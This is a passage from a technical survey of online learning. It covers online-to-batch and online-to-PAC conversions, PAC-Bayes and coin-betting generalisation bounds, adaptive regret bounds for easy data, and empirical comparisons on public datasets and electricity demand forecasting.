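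The conversion can still give the smaller bound when B is large. With d = 10, B = 1 and n = 10,000, it gives 0.0028, while (d + B²)/n, without its constant, gives 0.0011. With B = 10, the conversion gives 0.0051 and (d + B²)/n gives 0.011. The direct method takes less computation because it needs only two logistic regressions. The mixture takes up to order B³n⁵ steps, ignoring logarithms and the number of features. The best earlier algorithm with the same regret needed order B¹⁸n³⁷.

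The loss is larger when the class contains very irregular functions. Suppose we estimate an unknown function of d variables, with smoothness s (roughly, how many derivatives it has), from n noisy values. With a fixed sample, the best possible squared error falls like n^(−2s/(2s+d)). According to *High-Probability Minimax Adaptive Estimation in Besov Spaces via Online-to-Batch* (Liautaud, Gaillard and Wintenberger, 2026), the best known regret bounds for s below d/2 give only n^(−s/d). With d = 4, s = 1 and a million examples, these rates are 0.010 and 0.032.

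Liautaud and colleagues recover the faster rate while still averaging an online learner's predictions. They bound the learner's regret on random data directly, instead of using a bound that holds for every sequence. The squared loss provides a negative term that controls the random fluctuations, and the algorithm clips unusually large gradients. It achieves the best rate with high probability without knowing the noise level or the smoothness. The slower rate in this problem therefore comes from using the worst-case regret bound, not from averaging.

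The conversion does not work in reverse, as Orabona notes, because some problems are easy to learn from a random sample but have no useful worst-case regret bound. Suppose each predictor labels a number between 0 and 1 according to whether it exceeds some threshold. An adversary can always present the midpoint of the interval where the threshold could still be and label it by tossing a coin. The learner then errs in half of the rounds on average, although some threshold fits every label. But if the numbers are random and one threshold is always right, any threshold that fits the first t examples has an expected error of order 1/t. The basic conversion still works in the random case because it needs low regret only on random data.

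### Taking gradients at the average

In the basic conversion, the learner computes gradients at its points xₜ but outputs the average x̄ of those points. Cutkosky's anytime conversion (2019) computes gradients at the running average instead. In round t, the learner picks xₜ, computes the average x̄ₜ of x₁, …, xₜ, and receives the linear loss with gradient ∇fₜ(x̄ₜ).

The proof uses the identity xₜ − x̄ₜ = (t − 1)(x̄ₜ − x̄ₜ₋₁). Applying convexity at x̄ₜ, once in comparison with x* and t − 1 times in comparison with x̄ₜ₋₁, gives

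∇F(x̄ₜ)·(xₜ − x*) ≥ tF(x̄ₜ) − (t − 1)F(x̄ₜ₋₁) − F(x*)

The right side telescopes to n(F(x̄ₙ) − F(x*)) when summed over rounds. The expected sum of the left sides is the learner's expected regret on its linear losses, so the excess risk is again at most regret divided by n. If the regret bound holds after every round, this guarantee does too, so the learner can stop at any time and use the point where it last computed a gradient.

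The running average also moves by at most D/t in round t. This makes gradients highly predictable if the learner is minimising one fixed smooth function, such as the average loss on a training set, and can compute its exact gradient. An optimistic algorithm can then use the gradient at the previous average as its guess. With weights proportional to t, Cutkosky's method reaches an error of order T^(−3/2) after T steps on a bounded set. Later variants match the T^(−2) rate of Nesterov's 1983 accelerated gradient method, which is the best possible for smooth convex functions.

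Yan, Zhao and Zhou (2025), in *Optimistic Online-to-Batch Conversions for Accelerated Convergence and Universality*, move the guess from the algorithm to the conversion. Before choosing xₜ, their method computes the gradient at

x̃ₜ = (x₁ + 2x₂ + … + (t − 1)xₜ₋₁ + txₜ₋₁)/(1 + 2 + … + t)

This is the new weighted average with the previous point in place of the one not yet chosen. The learner then steps from xₜ₋₁ against t times that gradient. In effect it sees its loss before choosing, so ordinary gradient descent has regret of at most D²/(2η) minus the sum of ‖xₜ − xₜ₋₁‖²/(2η). Because x̃ₜ is not quite the true average, smoothness adds at most s‖xₜ − xₜ₋₁‖² per round. With η = 1/(2s), the movement terms cancel, and dividing by the sum of the weights gives

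Error ≤ 2sD²/(T(T + 1))

After 100 steps this is about 0.0002·sD². Yan and colleagues show that their method takes the same steps as Nesterov's when the problem is unconstrained and the parameters are suitable. They are also the first to obtain the best rate for strongly convex smooth functions through a conversion. Another version adapts to unknown smoothness with one gradient per step, where an earlier method needed two.

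These rates describe how quickly an algorithm minimises a known function. On new data, gradient noise still adds an error of order Dσ/√n, which none of these conversions removes.

### Weighting by observed performance

Fixed weights that favour later rounds help only if later predictors are better. In *Adaptive Weighted Averaging*, Bhaskara, Cutkosky and colleagues (2026) choose the weights from the data. Their method tests each predictor from the first half of the run on one example from the second half that was not used to produce it. If every loss is 0 or 1, the method divides half of the weight equally among the predictors that passed their test, or among all those tested if none passed. It divides the other half equally among the predictors from the second half of the run. For losses between 0 and 1, each predictor passes with probability 1 minus its loss, and the method averages over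 these random outcomes.

Drawing a predictor with these weights never gives a higher expected risk than drawing one uniformly at random. The improvement depends on how much the risks vary. If a tenth of the predictors in the first half have risk 0.5 and the rest have 0.1, the expected risk falls from 0.14 with uniform drawing to about 0.123 with the weights. In the example with a gap of 0.1, the improvement would be much smaller, because even the learner's first choice passes its test about 90% of the time.

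The guarantee compares two ways of drawing a predictor. It does not cover the averaged predictor x̄, whose risk may be well below the average of the individual risks when the loss is convex.

Bhaskara and colleagues prove that setting the weights from the losses in the online run itself, without using any example twice, cannot work unless further assumptions are made. Even with two rounds, any rule other than equal weights does worse than equal weights on some problem, because the second predictor can depend on the first loss. They also show that with two predictors, no rule can always do at least as well as two different fixed weightings, so a rule that never does worse than equal weights must sometimes do worse than a weighting that favours the later predictor.

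## Generalisation bounds for algorithms that never ran online

Online-to-batch conversion covers only predictors that an online learner produced. Most learning algorithms process the whole sample at once. Their users know only the training loss, the output's average loss on the sample, which tends to understate the risk. The generalisation gap is the risk minus the training loss. *Online-to-PAC Conversions* (Lugosi and Neu, 2023) bounds this gap for any algorithm, using the regret of an online player that exists only in the proof.

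### The imaginary game

Let the sample again be n independent draws z₁, …, zₙ, with fₜ(x) the loss of predictor x on zₜ and F(x) its risk. The algorithm turns the sample into a probability distribution P over predictors. If it outputs a single predictor, P puts all its weight on that predictor. The risk, training loss and gap of the algorithm are then averages over P.

The player goes through the same sample one example at a time. In round t, it chooses a distribution wₜ over predictors using only the first t − 1 examples, and then sees zₜ. Each predictor has the cost

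cₜ(x) = fₜ(x) − F(x)

The player may know the data distribution, and therefore F. No real learner could, but nobody ever has to run this one.

Let hₜ = Σₓ wₜ(x) cₜ(x) be the player's cost in round t. A player that used P in every round would have a total cost of −n times the gap, by the definition of the gap. The regret against P is therefore Σₜ hₜ + n × Gap, and rearranging gives

Gap = (Regret against P)/n − (1/n) Σₜ hₜ

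The last term is zero on average, because the player chooses wₜ before seeing zₜ and every fixed predictor has expected cost zero. For losses between 0 and 1, this term adds at most √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the gap with probability at least 1 − δ, by the Hoeffding–Azuma inequality.

The output P depends on all n examples, so its costs need not average zero. Regret bounds still apply with P as the comparator, because they hold for every sequence and every comparator, including one chosen in hindsight.

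### Hedge as the player

Let the player run Hedge, starting from a distribution P₀ instead of equal weights. The mix losses then add up to

−(1/η) ln Σₓ P₀(x) exp(−ηS(x))

where S(x) is the total cost of predictor x. The earlier proof kept only the best action's term in the sum. To compare with a whole distribution P, multiply and divide each term by P(x). Since the logarithm is concave,

ln Σₓ P(x) (P₀(x)/P(x)) exp(−ηS(x)) ≥ −η Σₓ P(x) S(x) − KL(P‖P₀)

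where KL(P‖P₀) = Σₓ P(x) ln(P(x)/P₀(x)) is the relative entropy of P with respect to P₀. It is zero if the two distributions are equal, and large if P favours predictors that P₀ considers unlikely. The mix losses therefore exceed the total cost of P by at most KL(P‖P₀)/η.

The other part of Hedge's regret is at most η/8 per round, times the squared range of the costs. The costs lie between −1 and 1, which would make this η/2. But the player knows F, so it can use −F(x) as an optimistic guess of each cost. Only fₜ(x) remains unpredictable, its range is 1, and the term falls back to η/8. With probability at least 1 − δ, every algorithm therefore satisfies

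Gap ≤ KL(P‖P₀)/(ηn) + η/8 + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

With the best η, the first two terms add up to √(KL(P‖P₀)/(2n)).

This is a PAC-Bayes bound (PAC means "probably approximately correct"), a type that McAllester introduced in 1998. Such a bound limits the risk of a randomised predictor in terms of its training loss, and holds for all output distributions at once (*How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?*, 2025). Researchers call P₀ the prior and P the posterior, although P need not come from Bayes' rule.

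Suppose the shipping company picks one of its 100 weather services by any method. With equal prior weights, the relative entropy is ln 100 = 4.6. For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the gap is at most 0.030. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to each service separately gives 0.021, so the new bound is no improvement for a short list. It helps with large or infinite classes, and with outputs that spread their weight over many predictors. For example, an output spread evenly over half of the prior's predictors has relative entropy ln 2, however many predictors there are.

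For a single service, the relative entropy is known in advance. In general it depends on the sample, but the learning rate η must not. Lugosi and Neu solve this with a grid of learning rates, which adds a term in ln ln n and raises the bound in the example to about 0.037. A player that needs no learning rate avoids the ln ln n term but has larger constants, so its bound in the example is 0.063.

Most of the slack in the derivation is easy to identify. *The concentration game* (Balsubramani, 2026) gives an exact formula for the regret of Hedge. It shows that, at a fixed learning rate η, the concavity step above overstates the regret by the relative entropy of P with respect to Hedge's final weights, divided by η.

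### What the choice of player changes

The identity holds for every player, and every player has expected cost zero, so all players have the same expected regret against P, even one that plays the prior in every round. A better player only lets us prove a tighter bound on that regret.

The game also removes some of the regularities from earlier sections. Subtracting F(x) gives every predictor the same expected cost so, as with the fair coin, there is no gap Δ between them. But a second-order bound still helps if the costs are small.

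To get a fast rate, the random term must shrink too. Lugosi and Neu add a small surcharge ηfₜ(x)² to each cost. The player's expected cost is now positive, which leaves less room for a lucky run, and the random term falls from order 1/√n to ln(1/δ)/(ηn). Combined with an optimistic, second-order version of Hedge, this gives

Gap ≤ (KL(P‖P₀) + ln(1/δ))/(ηn) + 3ηV

for any fixed η up to 1/4, where V is the average squared training loss. If the chosen service made no errors in 10,000 days, η = 1/4 gives 0.0037. If it made 50 errors, the bound is 0.0074, still a quarter of 0.030.

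The rate is of order 1/n only if the relative entropy stays bounded and V is itself of order 1/n. At a constant error rate of 5%, the best η gives a bound of 0.024, which shrinks like 1/√n. Using zero as the guess instead of −F(x) replaces V with the variance of the losses. For example, a predictor with a loss of exactly 0.3 on every example has V = 0.09 but zero variance. The true variance is unknown, so later PAC-Bayes bounds estimate it from the sample.

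Players that follow the regularised leader with other penalties lead to other measures of how far the output has moved from the prior:

| Penalty | Value for one of 100 equally weighted predictors | Where it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Relative entropy | 4.6 | Losses within a fixed range |
| Chi-squared distance, Σₓ P₀(x)(P(x)/P₀(x) − 1)² | 99 | Losses with no upper limit but a finite second moment |
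| Relative entropy after adding Gaussian noise to both distributions | Depends on the distances between predictors | Very smooth losses and a single output |

The last penalty addresses a serious problem: relative entropy is infinite for any single coefficient vector if the prior is spread over a continuum of them, because each vector then has prior probability zero. Adding noise of standard deviation γ to each coordinate makes the relative entropy between two vectors at distance r finite, with value r²/(2γ²).

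When only the average gap over all samples matters, the best prior is the algorithm's average output distribution. The expected relative entropy is then the mutual information between sample and output, and Lugosi and Neu recover a 2017 bound by Xu and Raginsky, √(mutual information/(2n)). An algorithm with only 1,024 possible outputs has mutual information of at most ln 1,024 ≈ 6.9, so its average gap is at most 0.019 when n = 10,000.

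### When the examples are not independent

Weather records are rarely independent from day to day. A player that has seen yesterday's weather may have information about today's losses, so its expected cost need not be zero.

Abélès, Clerico and Neu (2024), in *Generalization bounds for mixing processes via delayed online-to-PAC conversions*, deal with this by making the player wait. In round t, it can use only examples up to round t − d. They assume that, given those examples, the expected value of F(x) − fₜ(x) is at most φ_d for every predictor, where φ_d falls as the delay d grows. Then

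Gap ≤ (Regret with delay d)/n + φ_d + √(2d ln(1/δ)/n)

Running d separate players, each responsible for every dth round, gives a bound on the delayed regret. If one player has regret of order √n over n rounds, the d players together have regret of order √(dn). The generalisation bound is therefore about what n/d independent examples would give.

If the dependence φ_d fades like e^(−d/τ) with τ = 5 days, the paper's choice of the delay d is τ ln n, rounded up. For 10,000 daily records, d is 47 days and the effective sample size is about 213. A delay of 25 days would raise the effective sample size to 400, but φ_d would be 0.007. When dependence fades only like 1/d, the rate slows from n^(−1/2) to n^(−1/3).

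*Generalization Bounds for Dependent Data using Online-to-Batch Conversion* (Chatterjee, Mukherjee and Sethi, 2024) uses a player without a delay. According to Abélès and colleagues, this gives weaker bounds and requires losses that change gradually with the predictor and a player whose choices are stable.

House prices depend on one another across space and have no natural order. For such data, Abélès, Clerico and Neu (2024), in *Online-to-PAC generalization bounds under graph-mixing dependencies*, link neighbouring examples in a graph and forbid the player to use any example fewer than d links from the current one. For n examples on a square grid, the effective sample size is of order n/d². The bound can be useless on uneven graphs. This happens, for example, when half of the examples are independent and the other half all depend on one another, even though discarding the second half would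 leave n/2 independent examples.

### Gamblers in place of players

*Tighter PAC-Bayes Bounds Through Coin-Betting* (Jang, Jun and colleagues, 2023) replaces the single player with an imaginary gambler for each predictor. The gambler for x starts with wealth 1 and bets a fraction of it, in either direction, on fₜ(x) − F(x). These outcomes have mean zero, so each gambler's expected wealth stays at 1, and so does the expected value of the average wealth over the prior. By Ville's inequality (1939), the probability that this average ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ.

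A good betting strategy ends with almost as much as the best constant fraction would have earned. Call that best wealth W*(x). For the strategy in the proof, the ratio between the two is at most about √(πn). The same concavity step as for Hedge then gives

Σₓ P(x) ln W*(x) ≤ KL(P‖P₀) + ln(√(πn)/δ)

for all sample sizes at once. A large gap would have made the gamblers rich, so a limit on wealth is a limit on the gap.

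Several known PAC-Bayes bounds follow by replacing ln W* with something smaller. For the service with 50 errors in 10,000 days, the right side is 14.4. The simplest replacement gives a gap of at most 0.076, and one based on the sample variance gives 0.0067. Keeping ln W* gives 0.0048. For losses of 0 or 1 and a single predictor, (ln W*)/n equals the relative entropy between a coin with the observed error rate and one with the true rate. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* attributes the fast rate of such bounds to this quantity. With no training errors, the relative entropy is at least as large as the true error rate, so the true error rate is at most 0.0014.

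Of the 14.4, ln √(πn) = 5.2 comes from not knowing the best fraction. *Cover meets Robbins while Betting on Bounded Data* (2026) studies betting strategies for which this term is of order ln n in the worst case but only ln ln n on almost every random sequence.

In *Better-than-KL PAC-Bayes Bounds*, Kuzborskij, Jun and colleagues (2024) replace √KL, the square root of the relative entropy, with a quantity of order √(KL × TV), up to logarithms. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and P₀ give to any event, and is never more than 1. Suppose the output gives probability 0.01 to an event whose prior probability was 0.01·e^(−10,000), and otherwise agrees with the prior. The relative entropy is about 100, but TV is at most 0.01, so their product is at most 1. When the output is a single service out of 100, TV is 0.99 and there is no gain. Kuzborskij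 and colleagues note that combining a known regret bound with Lugosi and Neu's identity gives a similar result. It is not known whether their bound is the best possible.

### Numerical comparisons

Jang and colleagues computed their bound on synthetic data for samples of 2 to 32,768 examples, averaging 20 repetitions at each size. They compared it with four earlier PAC-Bayes bounds, including McAllester's and one of Maurer's known to be very tight. Jang and colleagues' bound consistently gave the narrowest confidence intervals, which were often informative after a single example.

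In these tests, the prior and the output distribution were fixed in advance and close together, with relative entropies of about 0.04 in one experiment and 0.15 in the other. The comparison therefore measured mainly how well each bound handles random noise, and hardly tested what happens when an algorithm moves far from its prior. The coin-betting bound also takes more computation. There is an explicit formula for the output distribution that minimises McAllester's bound, but none is known for the coin-betting bound.

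### The price of a fixed prior

Users of these bounds must choose the prior before seeing the data, and a poor choice can make the bounds worthless. If a model has a million 32-bit parameters and the prior treats all settings equally, a single setting has relative entropy of about 22 million. The term √(KL/(2n)) is then below 1 only for samples of more than 11 million examples. A small bound does not imply a good predictor either, because an algorithm that ignores the data and outputs the prior has relative entropy zero but may have high risk.

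One remedy is to choose the prior using part of the sample and compute the bound on the rest. Jang and colleagues credit this technique with much of the recent success in obtaining informative bounds for deep neural networks.

Lugosi and Neu describe another remedy, which builds on older work by Audibert and Catoni. Their method draws 2n examples in pairs and tosses a coin to decide which of each pair goes into the training sample. The player may see all 2n examples in advance, but not the future tosses, so the prior may depend on the examples. This gives a useful bound for the threshold problem of the previous section, where ordinary PAC-Bayes bounds can be useless although learning is easy. With n = 10,000, thresholds can label the 20,000 different numbers in only 20,001 ways. If the prior gives each labelling equal weight, the relative entropy is 9.9 for any output, and the leading term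 in the bound on the difference between the two halves' losses is √(2 × 9.9/10,000), or about 0.045.

Most of these guarantees concern a predictor drawn at random from P, but users usually want a single fixed one. If the loss is convex, they can use the average predictor, as in online-to-batch conversion. For other losses, *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026) derives the exact penalty for replacing the random draw with the predictor at the mean of P.

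## The cases compared, in theory and on recorded data

Each of the seven regularities allows a smaller term to replace √T in the regret bound. The table gives the order of a leading bound for each, omitting constants and factors of ln ln T.

| Case | What replaces T | Order of the bound | Algorithm | What the learner must know | What the learner sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small total loss | L* | √(L* ln K) + ln K | Hedge, restarted as L* grows | Range of the losses | All K losses |
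| Clear gap | Δ | (ln K)/Δ | Decreasing-rate Hedge | Range of the losses | All K losses |
| Bernstein condition | B and β | (B ln K)^(1/(2−β)) T^((1−β)/(2−β)) + ln K | Squint | Range of the losses | All K losses |
| Predictable losses | Q_step | D√Q_step + sD² + DG | Optimistic gradient descent | Diameter D | One gradient |
| Drifting distribution | Q_noise and Q_drift | D(√Q_noise + √Q_drift) + sD² + DG | Optimistic gradient descent | Diameter D | One gradient |
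| Gaps with bandit feedback | Δₖ and ln T | Σₖ (ln T)/Δₖ | Tsallis-INF | Range of the losses | The chosen action's loss |
| Gap with corruption | Δ and C | (ln K)/Δ + √(C ln K/Δ) | Decreasing-rate Hedge | Range of the losses | All K losses |

None of these cases requires the learner to know the quantity that makes the sequence easy. But when the gaps are equal, the regret bound rises from (ln K)/Δ to about K(ln T)/Δ under bandit feedback, where the learner sees only the loss of the action it chose.

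### What the proofs share

Most of these proofs first bound regret on every sequence by a quantity that depends on the learner's own play. They then use the regularity to bound that quantity in terms of regret.

AdaHedge is a convenient example because a single first step serves four of the cases. Its regret R is at most √(AV) + c, where A = 4 ln K, c = (4/3) ln K + 2, and V is the total variance of the losses under the learner's weights. Suppose that a regularity implies

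V ≤ Q + aR

for some constants Q and a, in expectation if the losses are random. Then (R − c)² ≤ A(Q + aR) whenever R exceeds c, and solving this quadratic inequality gives

R ≤ √(A(Q + ac)) + aA + c

Only Q and a differ between the cases:

| Regularity | Upper limit on V | Q | a | Regret bound for ten actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small total loss | L* + R, the learner's total loss | L* | 1 | 37 if L* = 50 |
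| Gap | R/Δ | 0 | 1/Δ | 119 if Δ = 0.1 |
| Bernstein condition with β = 1 | BR | 0 | B | 33 if B = 2 |
| Gap and self-bounding constraint | (R + C)/Δ | C/Δ | 1/Δ | 530 if Δ = 0.1 and C = 2,000 |

None of these bounds grows with T. The bound for a gap is about a third of the bound of 342 that the two-phase proof gives for decreasing-rate Hedge.

The other cases differ in the second step. For β below 1, the limit on V contains a power of R, so the solution contains a power of T. The proof for Tsallis-INF applies the same idea to each action in each round, instead of to one total. For predictable and drifting losses, the negative movement term in the optimistic bound replaces the second step, so there is no need to solve for R.

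### Three sequences that separate the cases

Three sequences of 10,000 rounds show that no single quantity in the first table can stand in for the rest.

1. Two actions lose 1 independently at random, with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. The gap is 0.2, but even the better action loses about 4,000 in total.
2. One action never loses. A second loses 1 only in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and a third loses 1 whenever a fair coin comes up heads.
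3. Two actions have losses (1 + cos θ)/2 and (1 − cos θ)/2, where the angle θ makes one full turn every 100 rounds. Each action is better half of the time, and their totals tie.

The next table gives regret bounds for these sequences. The small-loss column is for Hedge tuned to L*, the second-order column is for AdaHedge, and the last column is for optimistic gradient descent with the best step size, using the previous loss as its guess for the next one.

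| Sequence | Worst case (Hedge) | Small loss | Gap | Second order | Variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Gap, high losses | 59 | 75 | 10 | 23 | 139 |
| 2. Perfect action | 74 | 1.1 | 1,320 | 12 | 102 |
| 3. Slow cycle | 59 | 84 | none | 62 | 4.7 |

On the first sequence, the small-loss and variation bounds grow like √T, while the gap and second-order bounds stay constant.

In the second case, the perfect action's lead over its closest rival after t rounds is only about √t. The largest gap Δ consistent with this lead over all T rounds is 1/√T, so a bound of order 1/Δ is again of order √T. The learning rate of decreasing-rate Hedge times the lead stays near 2√(ln 3), so the learner always keeps about 11% of its weight on the second action. Its regret therefore does grow, from about 13 after 10,000 rounds to about 110 after a million. The variation bound is large because it counts every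 change in the third action's losses, even though the learner soon stops playing that action. The second-order bound stays small because a loss between 0 and 1 is at least as large as its square, which gives the Bernstein condition with B = 1.

On the third sequence, only the variation bound is small. With a fixed cycle length, it grows like √T, as Hedge's worst-case bound does, but its constant is 13 times smaller. The learner switches soon after the better action changes, so its actual regret is below −2,000. Corruption cannot explain this sequence because the actions have equal total losses. Always playing the supposedly worse action therefore gives zero regret, and the self-bounding constraint requires C to be at least ΔT.

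The measures for drifting distributions are small only on the third sequence, where Q_noise is zero and Q_drift is about 10. On the first two, Q_noise is about 4,800 and 2,500.

Some cases overlap. Every gap implies the Bernstein condition. For smooth losses that are nonnegative everywhere, a bound based on gradient variation at the best fixed point implies a small-loss bound. The second sequence does not contradict this, because its linear losses are negative at some points outside the set of probability vectors.

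### Covering several cases with one algorithm

In the expert setting, AdaHedge covers the first two sequences, as do the second-order bounds of Squint and Adapt-ML-Prod. A quantile guarantee can be added only with a suitable choice of variance, because Freund's original proposal is impossible to achieve.

For convex losses, MetaGrad combines curvature, the Bernstein condition and a third case, a loss function f that never changes. Let x* minimise f. Each term (xₜ − x*)·gₜ in the linearised regret R̃ is then between 0 and DG, so its square is at most DG times the term itself. This gives V(x*) ≤ DG·R̃, and the quadratic inequality above turns MetaGrad's guarantee into

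R̃ ≤ 3DGA

with A of order d ln T, even if f has no curvature. Van Erven, Koolen and van der Hoeven (2021), in *MetaGrad*, also show that the hinge loss, a standard classification loss with a kink, satisfies the Bernstein condition with β = 1 for independent data on the unit ball.

One drawback of this breadth is the extra computation. MetaGrad runs up to log₂ T learners, at most 30 for a billion rounds, and each one updates a d × d matrix. One faster version runs a separate copy for each coordinate, and another keeps only an approximation of the matrix.

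Constants also matter. In ten dimensions, with D = 2 and G = 1, MetaGrad's explicit regret bound after 10,000 rounds is at least 564, even if V is zero, while the bound for online gradient descent is 200. MetaGrad's bound can be the lower one only after about 185,000 rounds.

UniGrad adapts to gradient variation as well as unknown curvature, so it also covers small losses and drifting distributions. Zhao and colleagues reduced the number of learners it runs from order (ln T)² in their earlier version to order ln T. To make it work without knowing T, they add learners during the run as the observed losses require. Restarting on doubling intervals would multiply the regret by powers of ln T, a large increase for bounds that are themselves logarithmic.

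### Mixing a cautious learner with an opportunistic one

All of these algorithms build adaptation into one particular method. *Exploiting easy data in online optimization* (Sani, Neu and Lazaric, 2014) introduced an early general alternative called (A,B)-Prod. It takes any two algorithms without modifying them, a cautious one with a worst-case guarantee and an opportunistic one that does well on easy data.

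The opportunistic algorithm has a fixed weight of 1 − η, where η is at most 1/2, and the cautious one starts with weight η. Let δₜ be the opportunistic algorithm's loss in round t minus the cautious one's. After each round, the scheme multiplies the cautious algorithm's weight by 1 + ηδₜ. In each round, the scheme follows each algorithm with probability proportional to its weight.

The proof tracks the total weight W, which starts at 1. If p is the probability of following the cautious algorithm, a round multiplies W by 1 + ηpδₜ, which is at most exp(ηpδₜ). The exponent is η times the amount that the scheme gains on the opportunistic algorithm in that round. Since W never falls below 1 − η,

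Loss of the scheme − loss of the opportunistic algorithm ≤ ln(1/(1 − η))/η ≤ 2 ln 2

or about 1.4, however long the game lasts.

For the other comparison, W is also at least the cautious algorithm's final weight. Using ln(1 + x) ≥ x − x² for x ≥ −1/2 gives

Loss of the scheme − loss of the cautious algorithm ≤ ln(1/η)/η + η Σₜ δₜ²

Let b be an upper bound on the opportunistic algorithm's total loss. If the cautious algorithm loses less than the opportunistic one, the sum of squares is at most 2b. Otherwise, the first comparison is enough. With η = ½√(ln b / b), the added regret is at most 2√(b ln b). A later version sets η from the observed losses, so it doesn't need b as an input.

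According to Sani and colleagues, Hedge is unsuitable for this step because it mixes the two algorithms using only the difference between their total losses, and any mixing rule that does this has added regret of order √T against both algorithms.

The scheme can be compared with FlipFlop when it uses follow the leader as the opportunistic algorithm and AdaHedge as the cautious one. If follow the leader has regret 20, the scheme guarantees about 21 and FlipFlop 117. FlipFlop does better on hard data. With ten actions, 10,000 rounds and b = 5,000, the scheme adds 413 to AdaHedge's 166, for a total of 579, compared with about 530 for FlipFlop. The difference grows with T because of the factor √(ln b).

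*Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) cites a 2008 theorem of Even-Dar and colleagues about two actions with full feedback. Any algorithm with worst-case regret of order √T against the better action must, on some sequence, also have regret of order √T against the average of the two. An algorithm that stays within a constant or a logarithm of a given baseline must therefore have worst-case regret above order √T, though the theorem does not specify how far above.

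*Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* adds adaptation to random losses. Its algorithm's regret is of order (ln T)² both against a baseline and on random losses with a gap. On adversarial losses, the regret is of order √T up to logarithms, under a restriction on how the adversary adapts. Hu and colleagues extend this combination to problems where the learner chooses a set of items and sees only their losses. Their regret against the baseline is of order ln T, provided that the baseline sometimes chooses each item.

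### Regret on standard data sets

Researchers often test these algorithms on synthetic losses, as Gao and colleagues and Freund and colleagues did in 2026. Synthetic losses let the experimenter control how easy the sequence is. With recorded data, L*, V and guess error can still be computed afterwards, because they are sums over observed losses or gradients. The gap, the Bernstein constants, the noise and the drift are properties of an unknown distribution, and the corruption level depends on losses that nobody observed.

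Van Erven and colleagues tested MetaGrad on 17 public data sets for classification and regression, with 252 to 581,012 examples and 6 to 300 features. They used two loss functions for each data set, making 34 cases. They compared MetaGrad with two forms of online gradient descent and with AdaGrad, which gives each coordinate its own step size. They set each algorithm's step size as its theory recommends, using the size of the best coefficient vector, which a real learner would not know.

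In the table, a win means regret within one unit of the lowest. The third column compares each algorithm with gradient descent whose step size falls like 1/√t. The last column compares the regret of the best of 28 settings, chosen in hindsight for each case, with AdaGrad's.

| Algorithm | Wins out of 34 | Median regret ratio, recommended setting | Median regret ratio, best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
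| AdaGrad | 0 | 3.54 | 1.00 |
| Gradient descent, step set from gradient lengths | 0 | 1.41 | 0.99 |
| Gradient descent, step falling like 1/√t | 1 | 1.00 | 1.07 |
| MetaGrad, one copy per coordinate | 12 | 0.32 | 1.15 |
| MetaGrad, full matrix | 21 | 0.25 | 1.01 |

With the recommended settings, some version of MetaGrad had the lowest regret in all but one case. On the largest data set, with logistic loss, the full version had regret 3,663, compared with 14,042 for gradient descent. But MetaGrad's advantage over AdaGrad and gradient descent almost disappeared when every algorithm used its best setting. In one case, tuning reduced AdaGrad's regret from 86,921 to 1,147. Van Erven and colleagues conclude that MetaGrad probably did better because it finds a good learning rate by itself. This is useful in sequential problems, where nobody can tune in hindsight.

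The experiments do not show that the data were easy in the sense of any theorem. We cannot tell from the regret at the end of each data set whether it grew like ln T or like √T. The researchers were surprised that gradient descent did better with step sizes proportional to 1/√t than with step sizes set from gradient lengths, since worst-case bounds favour the latter. They rejected the known results for easy random data as an explanation because those results are not precise enough to account for the difference, and because it seemed implausible that most of the data sets would satisfy the conditions to the same degree.

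### Combining forecasts of electricity demand

Electricity companies must match production to demand, and often have several models for forecasting demand. Devaine, Gaillard and colleagues (2012), in *Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating specialized experts*, combined 35 models for Slovakia and 24 for France. The Slovakian test covered one hour of the day on 1,095 days, and the French test every half-hour on 320 days. Some models make no forecast on certain days, so comparisons with a single model or a fixed mixture are approximate.

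The table gives root mean squared errors. The online methods chose their own learning rates during the run. "On gradients" means the method uses linearised losses, which lets it compete with the best fixed mixture of models, not only the best single model. Fixed share is a version of Hedge that redistributes a little weight after every round, so it can follow changes in which model is best.

| Method | Slovakia (MW) | France (GW) |
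|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 31.1 | 0.724 |
| Best single model, in hindsight | 30.4 | 0.782 |
| Best fixed mixture, in hindsight | 29.2 | 0.683 |
| Hedge | 30.7 | 0.724 |
| Hedge on gradients | 28.4 | 0.640 |
| Fixed share | 27.8 | 0.658 |
| Fixed share on gradients | 28.5 | 0.623 |

Hedge on gradients had a lower error than the best fixed mixture in both countries. No upper bound on regret predicts this, but it can happen when the best mixture changes over time, as on the third sequence above. Fixed share did best in both countries and the weights in the Slovakian test never settled, which also suggest change. In France, the best sequence of models with at most 50 switches would have had an error of 0.534. But Devaine and colleagues did not measure gradient variation or drift, so the link to those theorems is a guess.

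The learning rates from worst-case theory were far too low. On the French data, they gave almost the same forecasts as equal weights. For Hedge on gradients with the Slovak data, the best rate tested was 5,000 times the theoretical one.

The published figures allow a rough check of the small-loss theory for ordinary Hedge in Slovakia. Demand never exceeded 1,020 MW, so dividing each squared error by 1,020² gives losses between 0 and 1. If the best model had made a forecast every day, its total loss over the 1,095 days would have been about 0.97. The small-loss bound on regret is then 6.2, compared with a worst-case bound of 44. The small-loss theory also suggests a learning rate of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ per squared megawatt. The best rate tested was 4 × 10⁻⁶, while the worst-case theory gave 8 × 10⁻⁸.

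This sequence therefore has a small total loss, but that may not be why Hedge did well. Squared error is exp-concave, so with a suitable learning rate Hedge's regret is at most 2 ln K, or 7.1 here, on any sequence. Hedge's actual regret was about 0.02, and both this bound and the small-loss bound are far too loose to show whether the small loss or exp-concavity explains it.

Gaillard and Goude (2015) later repeated the French test with newer data in *Forecasting Electricity Consumption by Aggregating Experts*. They combined three models built on very different statistical methods and tested the combinations on 244 days in 2011 and 2012. The best single model had an error of 744 MW and the best fixed mixture 629 MW. Four online methods had errors between 624 and 638 MW. One of them, ML-Poly, sets a separate learning rate for each model from the squared differences between its losses and the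 learner's, much like Adapt-ML-Prod. It did as well as the methods that searched over a grid of learning rates, and ran much faster.

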